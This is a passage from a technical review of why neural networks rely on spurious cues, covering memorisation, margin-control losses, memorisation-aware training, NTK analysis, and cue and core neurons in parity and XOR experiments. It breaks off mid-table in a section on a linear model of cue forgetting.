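How easily a model can memorise examples depends on how many features it can use to do so. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that increasing a model's size well beyond what it needs to fit its training data lowered average test error but could raise error on minority groups. They traced the effect to the balance of majority and minority examples and to how clearly the cue stands out from noise. In their linear analysis, the cause is a bias towards solutions that memorise fewer examples, which favours the cue because a classifier that uses it has to memorise only the minority examples.

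These results don't transfer directly to standard training. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues gave the minority groups extra weight in the loss, which, as Bombari and Mondelli point out, leaves open the effect of model size without reweighting. Another difference, which Puli and colleagues raise, is that the cue in the 2020 paper's linear setting carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, so even an ideal classifier would use it.

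Reweighting also leaves the max-margin solution unchanged. This did no harm in the two-weight model because that solution ignored the cue, but with memorisable inputs the solution may rely on it. Deleting majority examples until the groups are equal in size does change the solution, because neither group is then easier to memorise. However, Puli and colleagues warn that the smaller dataset is easier to overfit.

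### How memorisation removes the pressure to drop the cue

The norm argument describes where training ends. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) examines how training gets there, using a similar dataset with ρ = 0.9 in training, a cue scaled up by a factor of 5, and no correlation at test time. It reports runs with and without example-specific noise.

Without the noise, the classifier learned the cue first and was soon nearly perfect on the majority. The remaining loss came from the minority, and the classifier had to use the core input more to reduce it. Test accuracy became perfect in both groups, but that doesn't show that the cue no longer contributed, and the two-weight result suggests that it still did to some extent. With the noise, the classifier also learned the cue first, but it then fitted the minority examples through their individual noise. Training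 loss went to zero, but the classifier failed on new minority examples.

The gradient formula shows why memorisation matters. Suppose the core feature contributes 1 to a minority example's margin and the cue contributes −2, giving a margin of −1. The example's pull on the weights is then 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73, which lowers the cue weight and raises the core weight. If the memorised noise adds 6, the margin becomes 5 and the pull drops to 0.0067, about 110 times weaker. The example now does almost nothing to change the cue and core weights, even though the contributions from the cue and core are the same as before.

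Bayat and colleagues also prove a result for the limit where the number of examples n grows and weight decay shrinks towards zero more slowly than 1/√n. In that limit, the classifier's predictions on new examples follow the core feature if there is no example-specific noise. Adding such noise makes them follow the cue, even where the cue is wrong, provided the cue is large enough and the number of noise inputs d is much greater than ln n. The condition on d can't be sufficient by itself, because a linear classifier with far fewer inputs than minority examples could not fit them all in training and still get new ones wrong. Presumably d also has to grow with the size of the minority.

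They describe the outcome as a failure to learn the core feature, which is different from learning it and still relying on the cue. In a linear classifier, every training example pushes the core weight up, so a classifier that starts from zero always learns the core feature to some extent. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, the cue outweighed the core feature. If a neural network memorises the minority examples early, the gradients may become tiny before its hidden layers have built the core feature.

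A network can have low accuracy on new minority examples because it never learned the core feature, or because it learned the feature but still relies on the cue. Only a network that has learned the core feature can be used to test whether learning it displaces the cue. Puli and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 units on 3,000 examples of their data, with d = 100. After 40,000 passes, its training loss was below 10^−10 and its test accuracy was below 40%. Either explanation fits this result. Refitting the final layer on data with an uninformative cue could help separate them, since a large recovery in accuracy would show that the hidden units already encoded the core feature.

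### Losses that penalise excess margin

If training for ever larger margins causes the classifier to rely on the cue, a loss that discourages such margins should reduce that reliance. A classifier that uses only the core feature can give every example the same margin, while one that relies on the cue and memorises exceptions tends to give different margins, usually larger ones for the majority.

Puli and colleagues prove that, in their linear data, the cue and noise weights are all zero with probability 1 if d < n and every training example has exactly the same positive margin. With more examples than weights, no non-zero combination of the random inputs can produce the required values on every example.

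They propose a family of losses called MARG-CTRL, for margin control, which fall as the margin grows up to a point and then rise. The simplest, spectral decoupling, comes from earlier work and adds a penalty on the squared output f:

ln(1 + e^(−yf)) + λf².

Here λ is the strength of the output penalty, not of weight decay. A second version, marg-log, replaces f² with ln(1 + f²). The other two change the cross-entropy term. σ-damp shrinks large margins before computing the loss, and σ-stitch reverses the slope of the loss beyond a chosen margin.

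Margin control reached 100% test accuracy on the linear data within 5,000 passes, and it also reached 100% with the small neural network. These results show that the remedy works, but at d = 300 they don't show that the max-margin limit caused the problem, because that limit would also have good test accuracy. The penalties also give the loss a finite minimum, so training no longer has to push the weights towards infinity with vanishing gradients. Faster convergence could explain much of the gain.

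Puli and colleagues then tested the losses on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, where the cue is the mention of a demographic group. The table gives worst-group accuracy, first with group labels available for tuning and then with class labels only. The ranges are standard deviations over two runs.

| Loss | CelebA, group labels | CivilComments, group labels | CelebA, class labels only | CivilComments, class labels only |
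|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 72.8 ± 9.4 | 60.1 ± 0.4 | 57.5 ± 5.8 | 60.7 ± 1.5 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 ± 1.1 | 68.4 ± 1.8 | 74.2 ± 1.4 | 66.8 ± 0.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 ± 2.5 | 69.9 ± 1.1 | 70.3 ± 0.3 | 67.8 ± 1.3 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 0.4 | 70.8 ± 0.3 | 65.6 ± 0.2 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 ± 2.2 | 67.8 ± 2.8 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 66.0 ± 1.0 |

Every version improved on standard training, including on Waterbirds. The CelebA gain in the first column is uncertain because there were two runs each and the baseline's standard deviation is about as large as the gain. The improvement is clearer without group labels for tuning. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay moved standard training's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. The best of these runs stopped after 13 passes through the data, with a loss of about 0.4 in both the majority and the minority.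 Puli and colleagues take this as a sign that large learning rates and weight decay can also control margins.

### Using held-out predictions to detect memorisation

Bayat and colleagues developed memorisation-aware training (MAT), which uses memorisation as a signal. A network that has memorised an exception classifies it correctly in training, but a network that relies on the cue and never saw the exception will get it wrong. MAT first trains two auxiliary networks on random halves of the data and collects each one's predicted probabilities on the other half. While training the main network, it adds the logarithm of these held-out probabilities, after calibration, to the network's scores.

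The held-out prediction already favours the correct label on majority examples, so the loss is low and learning the cue does little to reduce it further. On minority examples it favours the wrong label, and the main network has to overcome it. The final classifier omits the added term. On the synthetic data with example-specific noise, MAT learned the core feature and classified new minority examples correctly.

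With group labels for model selection, MAT raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA, from 69.5% to 74.0% on CivilComments, and from 67.9% to 74.6% on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The CelebA gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since Puli and colleagues got 72.8% from standard training with careful tuning.

These scores are weaker evidence for the memorisation account than the synthetic comparison is. XRM, the earlier method that supplies the auxiliary networks, uses their mistakes to infer the groups. Without any group labels, XRM scored 89.1% on CelebA, against MAT's 89.9%, and 72.2% on CivilComments, against MAT's 68.1%. Much of MAT's benefit may therefore come from identifying the minority examples, regardless of why the original network failed on them.

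### Is the max-margin bias the whole cause?

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that it is not. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. For very wide networks it stays nearly constant during training, so we can split the output into components, called eigenfunctions, and the network learns those with larger eigenvalues faster.

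Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, with most examples in clusters where the cue agrees with the label. The directions of these large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They also keep more influence after training with squared error. If the cluster centres are at right angles and have length 1, the final weight on the direction of a cluster containing a share π of the data has size

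π / (v + π),

where v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 0, every cluster gets a weight of 1 regardless of its size. With v = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09.

They then show that as the spectral decoupling penalty becomes very strong, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared error would give. Squared error doesn't push margins towards infinity, but the larger clusters still dominate. In a small network trained on four clusters, strong penalties also moved the boundary to the squared-error one, which tilted towards the large clusters only when the variance within clusters was substantial.

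This contradicts the claim that margin control is always enough, but it does not contradict Puli and colleagues' theorem. Their core input is exactly y, with no variance. We can see the difference by adding noise of variance τ² to the core input and fitting the core and cue by squared error. Relative reliance is then

(2ρ − 1)τ² / (1 − (2ρ − 1)²),

which at ρ = 0.9 is about 2.2τ². It is zero for a noise-free core input and 0.22 at τ² = 0.1. With a noisy core input, the cue helps to predict the label, and a classifier has reason to use it whatever happens to the margins.

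Lim and colleagues measured how closely different labels for real images align with the leading NTK components of a pretrained ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the labels that the network tended to follow by mistake aligned better than the true labels. This is only indirect evidence about what happens after convergence, because they chose the mistaken labels by inspecting the network's test predictions, and alignment mainly indicates how quickly a network can learn a label. Still, birds and faces vary a great deal within each group, which makes equal margins much harder to achieve than in the linear data. Some reliance on the cue could therefore survive even a loss designed to equalise the margins.

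## Networks trained on parity functions: cue and core held in separate neurons

In an experiment presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, Qiu and colleagues never showed their network the same example twice, which ruled out memorisation. The network also learned the core feature completely, so a failure to learn it cannot explain any remaining trace of the cue. They could then see what happened to the neurons that had learned the cue.

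### Parity and staircase functions

The inputs are lists of bits, each +1 or −1. One group of bits determines the core feature, a separate group determines the cue, and the rest are irrelevant. In some experiments both features are parities, and in others both are threshold staircases. The parity of a group of bits is their product. The threshold staircase of three bits is +1 if

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

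is at least zero, and −1 otherwise. Longer staircases add one more product for each extra bit. The number of bits is the function's degree.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Parity | Staircase sum | Threshold staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |

Changing x₁ to −1 reverses the sign of every result, which gives the other four cases. The first bit alone therefore matches the threshold staircase in six cases out of eight, and a network can start from that bit and add the others one at a time. Parity has no such starting point, because knowing any two of the three bits gives no information about the product. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier theory in which the difficulty of learning grows exponentially with degree for a parity but only polynomially for a staircase. They consider staircases the better model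 of real data, where learning simple structure helps a network learn more complex structure.

Each training example consists of random bits, drawn so that the core feature and the cue agree with probability ρ and disagree otherwise. The label is always the core feature. In the main experiments, ρ is 0.9. The parity task has a cue of degree 4 and a core feature of degree 10, and the staircase task has degrees 7 and 14.

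The degree-14 staircase task has slightly unbalanced classes, although the design calls for equal ones. Its sum is zero on about 21% of inputs, which are all labeled +1, so about 60% of the labels are +1. The parity task does not have this imbalance.

The network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Each neuron multiplies the bits by its own weights, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A final layer combines the 100 outputs. Training uses cross-entropy loss and batches of 64 new examples, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and, by default, no weight decay.

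### What the two measurements can detect

Qiu and colleagues first measure the correlation between the network's decisions and each feature, using random inputs where the cue does not predict the label. The correlation is 1 if the decision always matches the feature and 0 if the two are unrelated.

This test, like any based only on the network's decisions, misses a cue that the core feature outweighs. Once the core correlation reaches 1, the cue correlation must be 0.

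For the second measurement, they refit the final layer to predict one of the features from up to 2,000 balanced examples, then compute the same correlation on another set. This decoded correlation is more informative here than for a colour in an image, because no weighted sum of the raw bits correlates with a parity. The weights are the best evidence of whether the original final layer used the feature, and they are easy to interpret in this task because each hidden weight belongs to a known bit.

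### Cue neurons and core neurons

In the parity task, the network learned the cue first. According to the theory, this happens because gradients at the start of training are larger for parities of lower degree. For 21 input bits and hidden weights that all start at 1, the theory's formula gives the cue bits an advantage about 16 times that of the core bits at ρ = 0.9, and about 4 times at ρ = 0.6. In the staircase task, the network learned both features at once, beginning with the shortest products.

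In both tasks the neurons split into cue neurons, whose largest weights were on the cue bits, and core neurons, whose largest weights were on the core bits. Nearly all the neurons that learned the cue early kept their large cue weights for the rest of training. The core neurons had not responded to the cue at the start, and their weights on the core bits grew gradually.

The final layer also kept substantial weights on the cue neurons. The table gives average weights before and after Qiu and colleagues refitted that layer with the hidden layer frozen.

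| Final layer | Parity: core neurons | Parity: cue neurons | Staircase: core neurons | Staircase: cue neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Refitted on data with the original correlation | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

These averages do not measure relative reliance directly, but they can be compared between the two refits, which used the same hidden layer. In the parity task, the final layer gave the cue neurons about 16 times as much weight when the cue still predicted the label as when it did not. The cue neurons must therefore carry information that is useful only when the correlation holds.

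Refitting on the original correlation also reduced the cue's share, even though the data had not changed. In the two-weight classifier, relative reliance on the cue keeps falling as the core weight grows. This may explain the drop, because a refit can take that process much further than slow training of the whole network. Regularisation during the refit could have had a similar effect by selecting fewer neurons.

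A four-layer network trained on staircase functions of degree 10 and 14 split in the same way, with core neurons in one layer receiving input mainly from core neurons in the layer below. LaBonte and Muthukumar also report disjoint subnetworks in simulations with a much simpler cue, a single bit, but they call this evidence preliminary.

### Forgetting at low agreement rates

At high ρ, the decoded cue correlation and the total weight in the cue neurons stayed high in both layers through long training, even when Qiu and colleagues added regularisation. At ρ of around 0.6, both fell as the network learned the core feature, so the network partly lost the cue even though its training data had not changed.

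A high agreement rate slowed the learning of the core feature, but even at ρ = 0.99 the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly. Every batch was new, so the network kept receiving minority examples it had never seen, about 1 in every 100 examples.

Results were often worse with a fixed training set than with fresh data. On 20,000 parity examples, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and results depended heavily on the random starting weights. On 60,000 staircase examples, with a cue of degree 10, a core feature of degree 14 and ρ = 0.9, the core correlation reached 0.56, compared with 0.76 for a network trained on balanced data. Refitting the final layer on balanced data raised it only to 0.62, so most of the shortfall must have come from the hidden layer, which had learned the core feature less well. The finding that a cue can persist alongside a fully learned core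 feature comes from the runs with fresh data.

### The argument for persistence

Qiu and colleagues explain the persistence with an idealised network, but they do not prove that training produces one.

1. The output is the sum of two parts. One comes from cue neurons that read only cue bits, the other from core neurons that read only core bits.
2. Each part responds uniformly. The core part contributes the same amount a towards the correct label on every input, and the cue part contributes the same amount b towards the label that the cue indicates.
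3. Cue neurons receive no gradient on their core bits, so gradient descent cannot turn them into core neurons. This is their Lemma 4.
4. The core contribution a stays finite, because training stops at some point. The value of b that minimises the loss is then above zero.

They base the first two premises on their experiments and say that proving the two subnetworks stay disjoint looks particularly difficult. They also assume, again from observation, that the cue part stays at its best value while the network learns the core feature.

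Lemma 4 follows from how neurons activate. If the cue bits alone determine whether a neuron is active, the core bits vary freely while it is active. Any single core bit is uncorrelated with the label, because the label is the product of all ten core bits. The updates to that bit's weight therefore average to zero.

The lemma's condition is slightly too weak to guarantee a zero gradient. It requires each of the neuron's cue weights to be larger than all its core weights combined. But if the four cue weights are all 1 and the core weights add up to 0.5, the cue terms cancel in the 6 of 16 cue patterns that have two positive and two negative bits. The core bits then determine whether the neuron is active, so the gradient is not necessarily zero. For the proof to work, the cue terms together must outweigh the core terms on every input. Adding a suitable constant to the neuron's sum would guarantee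 this.

Even with that repair, Lemma 4 explains only why the core feature grows in other neurons. It does not show whether the cue neurons keep their cue weights, since a neuron could lose those without gaining any core weights. Premise 4 is needed for that, and the argument for it depends on the loss. Under the first two premises, the average loss has the same formula as the two-weight classifier's, with the contributions a and b in place of the weights c and s.

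Qiu and colleagues mistakenly remark that the best b goes to zero as a grows without limit. In their own formula, as in the two-weight case, the best b goes to ½ · ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), and only the ratio b/a goes to zero. The last column of the table below shows why the cue remains useful when a is large. Once a is large, using the best b instead of b = 0 multiplies the loss by 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)), whatever the exact value of a.

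| ρ | Best b before the core feature is learned | Best b for large a | Share of the core contribution at a = 15 | Reduction in loss from keeping the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.4% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 7.3% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 15% | 80% |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a = 15 is about as large as a core contribution is likely to get in practice.

The correction strengthens their case for persistence. The cue's contribution should stay above zero even with unlimited training, so that conclusion doesn't need the fourth premise. Finite training matters only for relative reliance on the cue, which would fall to zero if training never stopped.

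The formula explains the forgetting at low ρ less well. It predicts that the best cue contribution halves at every agreement rate, but the experiments showed a decline at ρ of about 0.6 and little or none at high ρ. This may be partly because dropping the cue altogether at ρ = 0.6 would raise the loss by only about 2%, so even a weak disturbance from the growing core neurons could gradually remove the cue. A weak cue is also harder to decode from a sample of 2,000 examples. Measuring b directly, by changing the cue bits and recording the change in output, would help distinguish these explanations.

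### How far the split extends to images

The split is harder to find in image networks because their hidden weights do not belong to known features. Qiu and colleagues refitted the final layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the cue, then counted the neurons that received large weights in each fit. They did this for Waterbirds, CelebA and Domino, a dataset of paired images in which the core feature is a truck or a car and the cue is a handwritten 0 or 1.

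Few neurons appeared in both counts, but two small random selections from the 2,048 inputs to the final layer of ResNet-50, the network used for Waterbirds and Domino, would also rarely overlap. The last column of the table gives the overlap expected by chance, assuming the same network was used for CelebA.

| Dataset | Neurons for core feature | Neurons for cue | Shared | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
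| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Domino | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

The overlap is no smaller than expected by chance, so the counts are not evidence that training kept the features apart. When Qiu and colleagues removed the weights on the shared neurons, the decoded core correlation on Waterbirds fell from 0.834 to 0.779 and the decoded cue correlation from 0.826 to 0.816. The changes on the other two datasets were also small. Each feature can therefore be decoded from neurons that the refit for the other feature hardly uses. This allows a refitted final layer to drop the cue, as last-layer retraining does on photographs, but a neuron with a large weight for one feature may still respond to both.

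Pretraining further complicates the Waterbirds result. A network trained on Waterbirds from random weights never learned the core feature. Networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs tend to have a high decoded core correlation from the start, so any separation between cue and core in them may have formed before they were trained on the cue.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on coloured handwritten digits, with a penalty that pushed most of the refitted weights to zero. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three received weight for the digit and a different one received weight for the colour. However, if three neurons were picked at random for the digit and one for the colour, there would be no overlap 91% of the time.

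There is also evidence that cue neurons are not always stable. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked individual neurons in image networks trained on coloured digits. Nearly all the neurons that responded more to the class than to the colour early in training continued to do so, but those that responded more to the colour often did not. In a fully connected network with a high learning rate, the paper found that a single large update could reset a neuron's growing use of the colour, and it suggests that misclassified minority examples caused these updates. If so, cue neurons can lose the cue, a possibility Lemma 4 leaves open, and how often they do may depend on the learning rate.

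### A game between two subnetworks

Li and colleagues' evolutionary-game model assumes that separate core and cue subnetworks already exist, and predicts which of them training will favour. It therefore cannot explain how the split arises, but it does suggest when a cue subnetwork might weaken.

In the model, each training example follows either the core strategy or the cue strategy at any time. An example with the core strategy strengthens the core subnetwork by one unit and weakens the cue subnetwork by γ, a number between 0 and 1. An example with the cue strategy strengthens the cue subnetwork by one unit and also strengthens the core subnetwork by γ. An example's payoff is the decrease in its own loss, which is squared error here, not cross-entropy. The strategy with the higher average payoff spreads to more examples, and a few examples also switch at random.

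Each strategy has a higher payoff when more examples use it, so the population tends to settle on a single strategy. Li and colleagues prove that with full-batch gradient descent, where every update averages over all the examples, the cue strategy wins in the long run if random switches are rare. With small random batches and a large enough training set, the core strategy wins. This is because a few examples with the core strategy can land in the same batch by chance, where they get the full core payoff even though they are rare in the dataset as a whole.

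The full-batch theorem states one of its conditions backwards. It limits how far the core subnetwork may be ahead of the cue subnetwork, but the proof needs a limit on how far the cue subnetwork may be ahead. With γ = 0.2 and an untrained core subnetwork, direct calculation shows that the cue strategy is easier to sustain only while the cue subnetwork's strength is below about 0.29, on a scale where 1 is enough to fit the labels. Above that, examples with the cue strategy have so little loss left to remove that the core strategy becomes easier to sustain.

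Li and colleagues then model how the strengths of the two subnetworks change over time. Their model has one term for random variation in the updates and another for noise in the data, which gradually stops learning. In their simulations, the cue subnetwork starts out much stronger than the core subnetwork. It keeps growing when there is little variation in the updates, but eventually begins to shrink when there is more.

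In the model, this forgetting depends entirely on γ, which sets how strongly the subnetworks interact. If every example uses the core strategy, the cue subnetwork loses γ units of strength for each unit that the core subnetwork gains. The cue starts at a strength of 0.4 and the core at 0.02, so without data noise the cue would end near 0.2 for γ = 0.2 and near zero for γ = 0.4. With γ = 0, the cue subnetwork could never shrink. Li and colleagues say they have not analysed γ in detail.

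Their experiment on coloured digits with ρ = 0.9 gives the model some support. They trained one network on the full dataset at every step and another on batches of 128, and both reached 100% training accuracy. They then compared the gradient of the output for each example, and these gradients grouped the examples by colour in the full-batch network and by digit in the small-batch network. Test accuracy was 97.10% for full batches and 98.06% for small ones, but the test set kept the colour correlation, so accuracy on it is a poor measure of how much either network relied on colour.

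Qiu and colleagues trained with batches of 64 and still found that the cue persisted at high ρ. This does not refute the model, because their very low learning rate kept the random variation in each update small. Their two groups of neurons also took input from almost entirely different bits, which may leave little of the interaction that forgetting requires in the model.

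## A network learning XOR beside a linear cue: the cue weight rises, then partly falls

Qiu and colleagues start their argument from a network that already has separate cue and core neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar instead follow a network as it trains from small random weights, on a task simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two bits, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The third bit is the cue and equals the label with probability ρ. The other bits are random and irrelevant.

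XOR is the parity of two bits with its sign reversed, so neither core bit is informative alone, but the cue bit is.

The network has one hidden layer of the same kind of neuron as in the parity experiments, and it multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight. A neuron that computes x₁ − x₂, for example, is active for only one of the four combinations of the two core bits, so the network needs four kinds of neuron to cover XOR. Two kinds are enough for the cue, one that responds to +1 and raises the output and one that responds to −1 and lowers it.

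Both layers train together on cross-entropy loss, again with new examples in every batch.

### What the proof covers

At the start of training, the network's output is close to zero and every example counts equally in the gradient. Because the cue bit correlates with the label, the gradient changes a neuron's cue weight even if that weight is zero. The core bits can strengthen a neuron's core weight, its component along x₁ − x₂ or x₁ + x₂, only when they decide whether the neuron is active, which rarely happens while the core weight is small. The initial gradient is larger for the cue weight than for the core weight by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms. Training then goes through three phases.

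1. In some neurons, the cue weight and the output weight start with opposite signs, so the neuron uses the cue backwards. Gradient descent pushes the cue weight through zero until the signs match. With learning rate η, this takes about √(log d / d)/η steps.
2. The cue weight grows exponentially for about log log d/η steps. The core weight can multiply at a similar rate, but it has had a much smaller push and stays far behind. By the end of this phase, the network's decisions follow the cue on almost every input.
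3. The cue weight grows more slowly while the core weight barely grows. This phase takes up most of the training.

In the third phase, the size s of a typical neuron's cue weight changes at each step by about

η · s · (ρ − 1/(1 + e^(−s²))).

The term s² appears because the output weight has grown to the same size as the cue weight, so the cue contributes about s² to the network's output. The margin is near s² on majority examples and near −s² on minority examples. As s grows, the majority examples contribute less gradient, which slows the cue weight's growth and removes most of the core weight's gradient. A large cue weight also determines by itself whether a neuron is active, so the core bits can rarely affect it.

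Theorem 3.2 shows that, with high probability, these phases produce a network that classifies almost all majority examples correctly and almost all minority examples wrongly. This holds if the minority share, 1 − ρ, shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of bits, d, grows. The theorem covers training for about log(d)/η steps, which is how long the network would need to learn XOR without the cue. The comparison comes from *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2024), which proves that a network of this kind can learn XOR alone when the number of examples is about d times a power of log d.

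The theorem does not establish whether the network would learn XOR later. Over the period it covers, the cue's contribution reaches only about log log d, or 1.5 for d = 100. The theorem's condition on the minority share ensures that the cue weight is still growing at that point, which rules out cases where the cue might weaken. For any fixed ρ below 1, this condition fails once d is large enough.

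### What the simulations show at a fixed agreement rate

With ρ fixed, the growth formula implies that the cue weight stops changing when s² = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). This is the log-odds that the cue is right, the same value that the two-weight classifier gives the cue when its core weight is zero. At ρ = 0.9, the cue's contribution, s², is 2.20, and s is 1.48.

LaBonte and Muthukumar expect the cue weight to overshoot the resting point and then shrink, which would let the core weight grow. They support this with simulations, mainly of networks with d = 100 and 10 hidden neurons, trained on batches of 5,000 with a learning rate of 0.05. When the minority share was large enough, the cue weight rose and then fell, and several neurons learned XOR around step 500. The neurons with large core weights were the ones with small cue weights, a split similar to that in the parity networks. More neurons learned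 XOR when the minority share was larger. The cue never fully disappeared, even at the lower agreement rates.

In separate simulations with 50 neurons, the minority group's average margin was strongly negative at high ρ. At lower ρ, it eventually became positive and the network classified both groups perfectly.

In the simulations, the cue weight does rise and then partly fall, but overshoot is probably not the cause. Under the growth formula, the weight approaches its resting point from below and stops there, as LaBonte and Muthukumar prove for very small steps. At ρ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.05, each step near the resting point covers only about 2% of the remaining distance, so the weight would not jump past it.

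A better explanation is that the cue weight's equilibrium falls as the network learns XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar note in an appendix that a growing core weight pushes the cue weight below its earlier equilibrium. If separate neurons carry the two features and their contributions add, the two-weight formula gives the size of the effect. At ρ = 0.9, the best cue contribution falls from 2.20 to 1.57 when the core contributes 1, to 1.28 when it contributes 2, and eventually to half its original value. A cue neuron's contribution is proportional to s², so halving the contribution lowers the cue weight by only about 29%.

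This estimate assumes that the same neurons continue to carry the cue. A neuron that switches from the cue to XOR could lose its cue weight entirely while the others keep theirs. Half the difference between the average majority and minority margins would measure the cue's total contribution, whichever neurons carry it.

### A single-neuron estimate of when XOR takes over

LaBonte and Muthukumar also estimate how long the core weight takes to overtake the cue weight. Their Lemma 5.1 is a proved statement about an idealised neuron, not about the full network. It assumes that

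- the neuron's cue weight is already at its resting point, s = √ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), and stays there,
- its output weight has the same size as its cue weight, and
- its core weight starts at a small value c₀ and has no effect on the margins until it catches up.

The core weight then grows exponentially, and the number of steps until it equals the cue weight is

ln(s/c₀) / (η · R), where R = 2ρ(1 − ρ) · ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

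For example, when c₀ = 0.01, η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.9, the cue weight is 1.48 and R is 2 × 0.09 × 2.197 = 0.396. The core weight must grow by a factor of 148, whose logarithm is 5.00, so the crossing takes 5.00/(0.05 × 0.396), or about 253 steps. With the same c₀ and η but ρ = 0.99, R falls to 0.091 and the crossing takes about 1,180 steps. The table gives the same calculation for other agreement rates.

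| Agreement rate ρ | Cue weight at rest | Growth rate R | Steps until the core weight catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.195 | 427 |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 0.444 | 215 |
| 0.9 | 1.48 | 0.396 | 253 |
| 0.95 | 1.72 | 0.280 | 368 |
| 0.99 | 2.14 | 0.091 | 1,180 |
| 0.999 | 2.63 | 0.014 | 8,070 |

These counts leave out the time the cue weight needs to reach its resting point. If the cue weight starts at 0.01, that adds about 250 steps at ρ = 0.9 and 220 at ρ = 0.99. Making the starting core weight ten times smaller also adds about 116 steps at ρ = 0.9 and 506 at ρ = 0.99.

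The estimate is of the same order as the 500 steps in the simulations, but this supports the formula only weakly. In another run at ρ = 0.9 with the same learning rate, the cue weight was still rising and the core weight was still suppressed in the last phase shown. That run may have ended before the crossing, or the formula may predict the crossing too early.

There are also two reasons to doubt the idealised neuron. First, in the first row of the table, the crossing takes longer at ρ = 0.6 than at ρ = 0.9, even though the cue is much weaker. As ρ approaches 0.5, the formula's crossing time goes to infinity, although a network with a useless cue can learn XOR. This happens because the lemma ties the output weight to the cue weight, so a weak cue leaves the neuron with almost no output and therefore almost no gradient.

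The other is that a neuron dominated by the cue should not be able to learn XOR at all. One such neuron has a positive output weight, is active exactly when the cue bit is +1, and has a core weight that multiplies x₁ − x₂. The core bits (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) both have the label +1. The first input raises the core weight and the second lowers it, and the two effects cancel if their margins are equal. If the core weight is already slightly positive, the first input has the larger margin and raises the weight less than the second lowers it, so the core weight shrinks.

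Lemma 5.1 leaves out this cancellation because LaBonte and Muthukumar derive its growth rule by treating an upper bound from the main proof as an equality. Because of the cancellation, XOR must grow mainly in neurons with small cue weights in the full network. This is consistent with the split in the simulations and with Qiu and colleagues' argument that cue neurons cannot turn into core neurons.

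One part of the calculation should still apply to those neurons. When the cue is at its resting point, each majority example pulls with strength 1 − ρ and each minority example with strength ρ. Weighted by their shares of the data, the two groups contribute equally to a total pull of 2ρ(1 − ρ). This total is 0.18 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.020 at ρ = 0.99, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. A reliable cue therefore reduces the gradient for every neuron, including those that could learn XOR, but some gradient remains at any fixed ρ below 1.

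There is still no proof for the full network with fixed ρ. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect that one will need new methods, because their main proof relies on the majority and minority margins being nearly equal and opposite, which stops being true once the network learns XOR.

### A linear model in which the cue seems to be forgotten

Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solve a different model in *Bias in Motion* and conclude, more optimistically, that the effect of the cue is transient. Their inputs form two clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin. The core feature is a fixed linear rule that labels each point. The cue is the cloud a point belongs to. The line joining the clouds' centres is tilted slightly towards the direction of the rule, so most points in one cloud have the label +1 and most in the other have −1.

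The classifier is also linear. It sees one new example per step and minimises the squared difference between its output and the label. When d is large, the randomness averages out and a few equations describe the whole course of training, with time t defined as the number of examples divided by d.

The equations contain two time scales,

1/(η(v + Δ)) for the cue and 1/(ηΔ) for the core rule,

where v is the squared distance of each cloud's centre from the origin and Δ is the variance within a cloud in any one direction. In the run that Jain and colleagues illustrate, v = 16, Δ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9. The time scales are then 0.12 and 20, which for d = 1,000 means about 124 examples for the cue and 20,000 for the core rule.

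Jain and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and each feature's direction. The weights first aligned almost perfectly with the cue, then turned away from it until they aligned almost perfectly with the core rule. The researchers describe such changes as forgetting features learned earlier.

Their equations also let us calculate reliance directly. The table below is for weights that start at zero. For the fourth column, we split the weights into a part along the cue and a part along the core rule, and calculate how much the cue part contributes to the output.

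| Time t | Cosine with cue | Cosine with core rule | Cue's own contribution | Accuracy on minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0% |
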